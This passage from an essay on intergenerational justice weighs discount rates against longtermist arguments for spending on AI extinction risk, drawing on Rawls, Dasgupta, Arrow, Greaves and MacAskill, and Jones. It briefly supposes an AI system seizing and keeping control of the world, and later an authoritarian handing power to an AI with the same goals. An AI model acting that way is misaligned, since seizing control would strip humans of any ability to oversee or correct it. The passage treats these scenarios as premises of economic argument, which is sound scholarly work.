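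One could add such a level by requiring people to save a third of their wealth until society reaches it, and then only a sixth, which keeps wealth constant. With b = 1 this would not be an equilibrium, because a generation whose children were going to keep wealth constant would still want to leave them 31%. Rawls can allow that, because he says that people may save for other purposes if they wish. His principle sets the minimum that a generation owes, while Dasgupta's equilibrium shows how much people with certain feelings would choose to leave. That amount may be above or below the minimum, depending on how much parents care about their children.

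The more recent debate concerns whether saving should really stop. Picchio argues that even on Rawls's own assumptions, people in the original position would choose continued growth. He starts with a problem in the revised test. The first generation to save gets nothing from its predecessors, so its members have no selfish reason to accept the principle. A person who might belong to that generation and who reasoned by maximin would choose no saving at all. Picchio illustrates the choice with these income levels:

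| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving until just institutions are secure | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving that always continues | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Picchio proposes using maximax here, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. He thinks this is reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is a lot to gain and even the worst outcome is tolerable. He argues that all three conditions hold, because the number of generations is indefinite, growth accumulates and the early saving rates are low. Maximax then favours some saving over none, and permanent saving over saving that stops. He sees no conflict with the rest of Rawls's theory, since Rawls later said that maximin reasoning mainly supports the principle protecting basic liberties.

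One worry is that maximax would favour keeping every earlier generation at 1 to make the last one enormously rich. Picchio replies that people in the original position can imagine being the first generation but not the last, because Rawls treats society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next. But this reply creates another difficulty, because if growth never ends and has no ceiling, there is no best outcome to maximise. In the linear economy, saving any constant share above one sixth eventually makes people richer than any given level, so maximax does not determine whether to save 20% or 80%. Only the requirement that early saving rates be tolerable limits the sacrifice, and Picchio leaves the exact rates open, as Rawls did.

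Other philosophers Picchio discusses disagree about what should happen once just institutions are secure. Steven Wall defends a principle similar to his, arguing that large gains to later people can justify some sacrifice by worse-off earlier ones. Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries hold that at that stage, with some exceptions, it is unjust to add to the stock or to run it down. Daniel Attas would permit further saving if it benefits the least advantaged.

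## What the critique implies for discounting in arguments about AI risk

Dasgupta and Rawls both asked what each generation owes the next, and both assumed there would be a next one. Longtermists, who think people should be especially concerned with making the far future go well, do not assume this. They argue that preventing human extinction matters enormously because so many people could live if humanity survives, and AI is one of their main examples of an extinction risk. If later people count for less than present ones, this argument loses most of its force.

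### The longtermist argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) start from the number of people still to come. Their most cautious estimate is 10^14, which assumes that humanity lasts a million years with 10 billion lives a century. Their main estimate is 10^24, because even a small chance that people settle other star systems, or that conscious digital minds come to exist, raises the expected number enormously. Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020) about the trillions of people whose existence may depend on how current generations handle dangerous technologies.

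They also assume that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs, and that people can act now in ways that have lasting effects. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Extinction is different because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. An AI system that seized control of the world might also keep it for as long as civilisation lasted.

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more this century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, it would save an expected 100 lives per $100, and if 10^24 are at stake, a trillion. Bednets against malaria, by comparison, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that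 they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

### Three reasons for discounting

The argument holds only if the pure discount rate is zero or very close to it. The table applies different rates to the cautious estimate of 10^14 lives, spread evenly over a million years.

| Pure discount rate per year | Weight on well-being 500 years away | Years of undiscounted well-being that the whole future is worth | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
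|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.61 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.4% | 0.14 | 250 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 1/148 | 100 | 0.01 |

At any discount rate above 0.4%, bednets do better. Adding more people to the future hardly changes this, because they would live so long from now. At 1%, someone living 10,000 years from now counts about 4 × 10^−44 times as much as someone alive today. The largest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill consider is a galaxy of digital minds with 10^34 lives a century. If it began 10,000 years from now, all those lives together would be worth less than a billionth of one present life.

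If the chance of catastrophe is instead 5%, the median in two surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite, every figure in the last column is fifty times larger, and AI safety beats bednets even at a discount rate of 1%. But at that rate, 63% of the value comes from the next hundred years, which Greaves and MacAskill don't count as the far future.

Another reason for discounting is that later people will probably be richer, which the curvature of the utility function, η, takes into account. Economists set the discount rate on consumption equal to the pure rate plus η times the growth rate of consumption. With η at 1.5 and growth of 1.2% a year, the second part is 1.8%. This part applies to dollars but not to lives, because extinction would take away people's whole lives, and their being rich is no reason to count those lives for less.

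People may also discount the future because later generations might not exist. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, defend "extinction discounting", which weights each generation by its chance of existing but counts everyone who does exist equally. They derive the rule from maximising expected total well-being, assuming that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's well-being has upper and lower limits. The first assumption also avoids Koopmans's impossibility proof, which concerned endless streams of well-being.

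Spending to reduce AI risk changes this discount rate. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another 1,000 years, and permanently halving the risk would double that. Reducing only this century's risk is worth less the more dangerous later centuries are, because humanity would be likely to die out soon anyway. Someone who expects the danger to stay at 0.1% a year should therefore use about 10^11 future lives instead of 10^14. But Greaves and MacAskill's figures are expected numbers, which should already allow for the chance of extinction, so discounting them for extinction would count that chance twice.

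### Arrow's argument from sacrifice

Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers reject pure discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting experts that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate. The two also cite Dasgupta's 2008 paper on climate change, but neither of his 1974 articles. Their work is connected to the 1974 critique through the later literature on discounting, especially Arrow.

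Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, accepted that morality seems to require treating all generations alike, but thought the consequences unacceptable. He made the same case in a lecture, *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1996). In his example, all goods perish, so nobody can save, except that the first generation has a chance to invest. Each unit it gives up provides a small benefit to every later generation for ever. Without discounting, the endless benefits outweigh any finite loss, so however much the first generation invests, it ought to invest more.

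Arrow conceded that this example is very artificial, since an investment that is possible today should also be possible later. The example is less artificial when applied to AI because, if longtermists are right, the people alive when advanced AI arrives can do something for all later generations that no later generation can do for itself.

Spending to reduce the risk can achieve only so much, because the risk cannot fall below zero and each further billion probably accomplishes less than the last. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects. But if 10^24 lives are at stake, even lowering the risk by one part in 10^16 is worth 100 million lives, so returns would have to diminish enormously before further spending stopped being worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited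 Role*, object that the argument would justify reducing risk "even at extreme cost to the present generation", and conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on it.

Arrow also considered a world where every generation can invest. The undiscounted utilitarian saving rate is then 1/η of income. He cited estimates that η is 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two thirds of income, and called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He tentatively proposed a pure discount rate of about 1% a year.

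If the return is 4% a year and η, the curvature of utility, is 1.5, a pure discount rate of 1% a year lowers the required saving only from 67% of income to 50%. But the same rate divides the value of a million-year future by 10,000. Dasgupta's remedy of raising η lowers saving without reducing the weight on future lives. People who object only to high saving rates therefore have little reason to choose pure discounting over a higher η.

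### Favouring oneself and one's own

Arrow based a second argument on self-regard. He argued that a person is an end and not merely a means to the welfare of others, so morality does not always require complete impartiality. He suggested that each generation gives its own well-being more weight than that of later generations, all of which it weights equally. Since the next generation will also favour itself, saving becomes a game like the one Phelps and Pollak studied. Arrow noted that Dasgupta had developed a similar game in the companion article of 1974.

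As in Dasgupta's equilibrium, generations in Arrow's game save roughly as if they discounted the future at a constant rate. The rate describes how much they save, not how much anyone values distant lives. This matters a lot for arguments about AI risk. If all future people count for a hundredth as much as present people, the cautious estimate falls from 100 lives per $100 to one, which is still forty times as many as bednets save for the same money.

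Partiality leads to ordinary discounting only if concern keeps falling with distance. Mogensen explores this possibility, which he calls "discounting for kinship", in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* (𝛿 is the pure discount rate). He finds several apparent limitations, but argues that they largely disappear for decisions that concern the global community as a whole. His talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* traces the idea to Arrow and takes its title from Nicholas Stern, who thought it was the only ethical argument for a positive 𝛿 with "some traction". Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend discounting on wider grounds, including equality and special duties.

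Greaves and MacAskill doubt that partiality supports enough discounting to defeat longtermism. Their doubt is well founded. At a rate of 1% a year, concern falls by about 30% with each 35-year generation. That drop is plausible between children and grandchildren, but much less so between the twentieth generation and the twenty-first, since both consist entirely of strangers. Arrow himself cited a survey in which people gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away.

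Alternatively, people could accept that the future is worth as much as longtermists think but deny that they must give up everything for it. This answers Arrow's worry more directly than discounting does, because his worry was about what morality may demand of a generation. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people have less freedom to refuse sacrifices when the stakes are very high, as in wartime. They allow that there may be a cap on the sacrifice morality can require, but think society is nowhere near it. A cap also makes no difference to a donor who has already decided how much to give and is choosing between bednets and AI safety, because the sacrifice is the same either way.

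### What saving models leave out

Dasgupta's model ranks ways of sharing wealth among generations that are certain to exist, so it doesn't directly apply to extinction. On the path 2, 4, 8 and so on, with v(C) = −1/C, the generations' well-being is −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, which adds up to −1. If humanity died out after the first generation and non-existence counted as zero, the total would be −1/2, so the model would rank extinction above survival. This ranking is an accident of where the scale's zero is set. Adding the same constant to every generation's well-being doesn't change which saving path is best, so economists studying saving can leave it out. The constant is crucial for extinction, though, because it determines how good it is to be alive at all.

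In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life at 7 − 1/C when η is 2, where C is consumption relative to today's American average. A year at that average is worth 6 units, which matches the usual American estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

On this scale, the curvature of the utility function no longer rules out large sacrifices by the present generation. If 8 billion people cut their consumption from 1 to 0.1 for 40 years, each would lose 9 units of utility a year, and the total loss would equal about 6 billion eighty-year lives at today's standard of living. With 10^14 lives to come, a utilitarian who does not discount would accept this loss to lower the risk of extinction by 0.006 percentage points. Raising η therefore helps answer Arrow's objection to high saving, but not the same objection to the longtermist argument.

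Plain maximin has a different problem, which is that it favours a generation that chooses to be the last. In the linear economy with a wealth of 48, the first generation can consume at most 40 if every later generation is to live equally well. If there are no later generations, it can consume all 48. People who never exist cannot be the worst-off, so the minimum rises from 40 to 48. Counting people who never exist as having nothing doesn't help, because some possible people will never exist whatever anyone does, so the minimum would always be the same. Maximin does count against a catastrophe that kills people, but no more if it kills everyone than if it kills a tenth of them in the same way.

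Rawls's revised savings principle is more useful. The people who choose it know that they exist and would want earlier generations not to have left them in great danger. They would then have to control AI risk for the sake of whoever comes next. This duty doesn't grow with the number of generations that might follow, so it wouldn't lead to the extreme sacrifices that the longtermist sum can justify. It protects people who will exist, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to make sure that anyone will exist.

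These difficulties largely disappear if the danger is a permanent dictatorship. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an authoritarian leader could use AI to suppress all opposition and then hand power to a system with the same goals. Many people would live in the future either way, so maximin can compare how badly off they would be. The dictatorship would also end the just institutions that Rawls thought saving was for. Greaves and MacAskill use such cases to answer people who think that extinction is not bad for those who would never be born.

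### Estimates based on people alive today

Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and the case for preventing it can rest on them alone. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average, at a cost of $12,500 each. Bednets save lives for about a third of that, so a donor who ignores future generations should still buy bednets. But US government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, about 800 times as much as the $12,500, so the spending is easily justified by their standards. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks.

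Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes as a baseline a one-time extinction risk of 1% that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a value of life of $10 million, η at 2, a discount rate of 1% a year and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

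| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| The value of life is $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also zero when the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline. Greaves and MacAskill also use a risk of 0.1%, but they assume that spending is far more effective. In their calculation, the first billion dollars removes 1% of the risk. In Jones's baseline, a billion dollars removes about 0.001% of it, taking US GDP as roughly $29 trillion. The conclusions depend heavily on which figure is closer to the truth, and neither comes from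 measurement.

The 2023 paper examines how large a one-time extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In its model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature (η) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
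| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At η = 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7 units, however much people consume, and ordinary growth eventually brings it close to that limit. At Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, the future is worth 325 units with ordinary growth and 350 with infinite consumption, so a risk above 7.1% outweighs the gain. A higher η therefore lowers both the acceptable risk and the saving rate.

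Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. If AI only makes people richer, giving the future more weight makes extinction worse, and the acceptable risk at η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because longer lives benefit all the later generations that now count for more. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, so the population eventually doubles. A utilitarian who does not discount would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that doubling.
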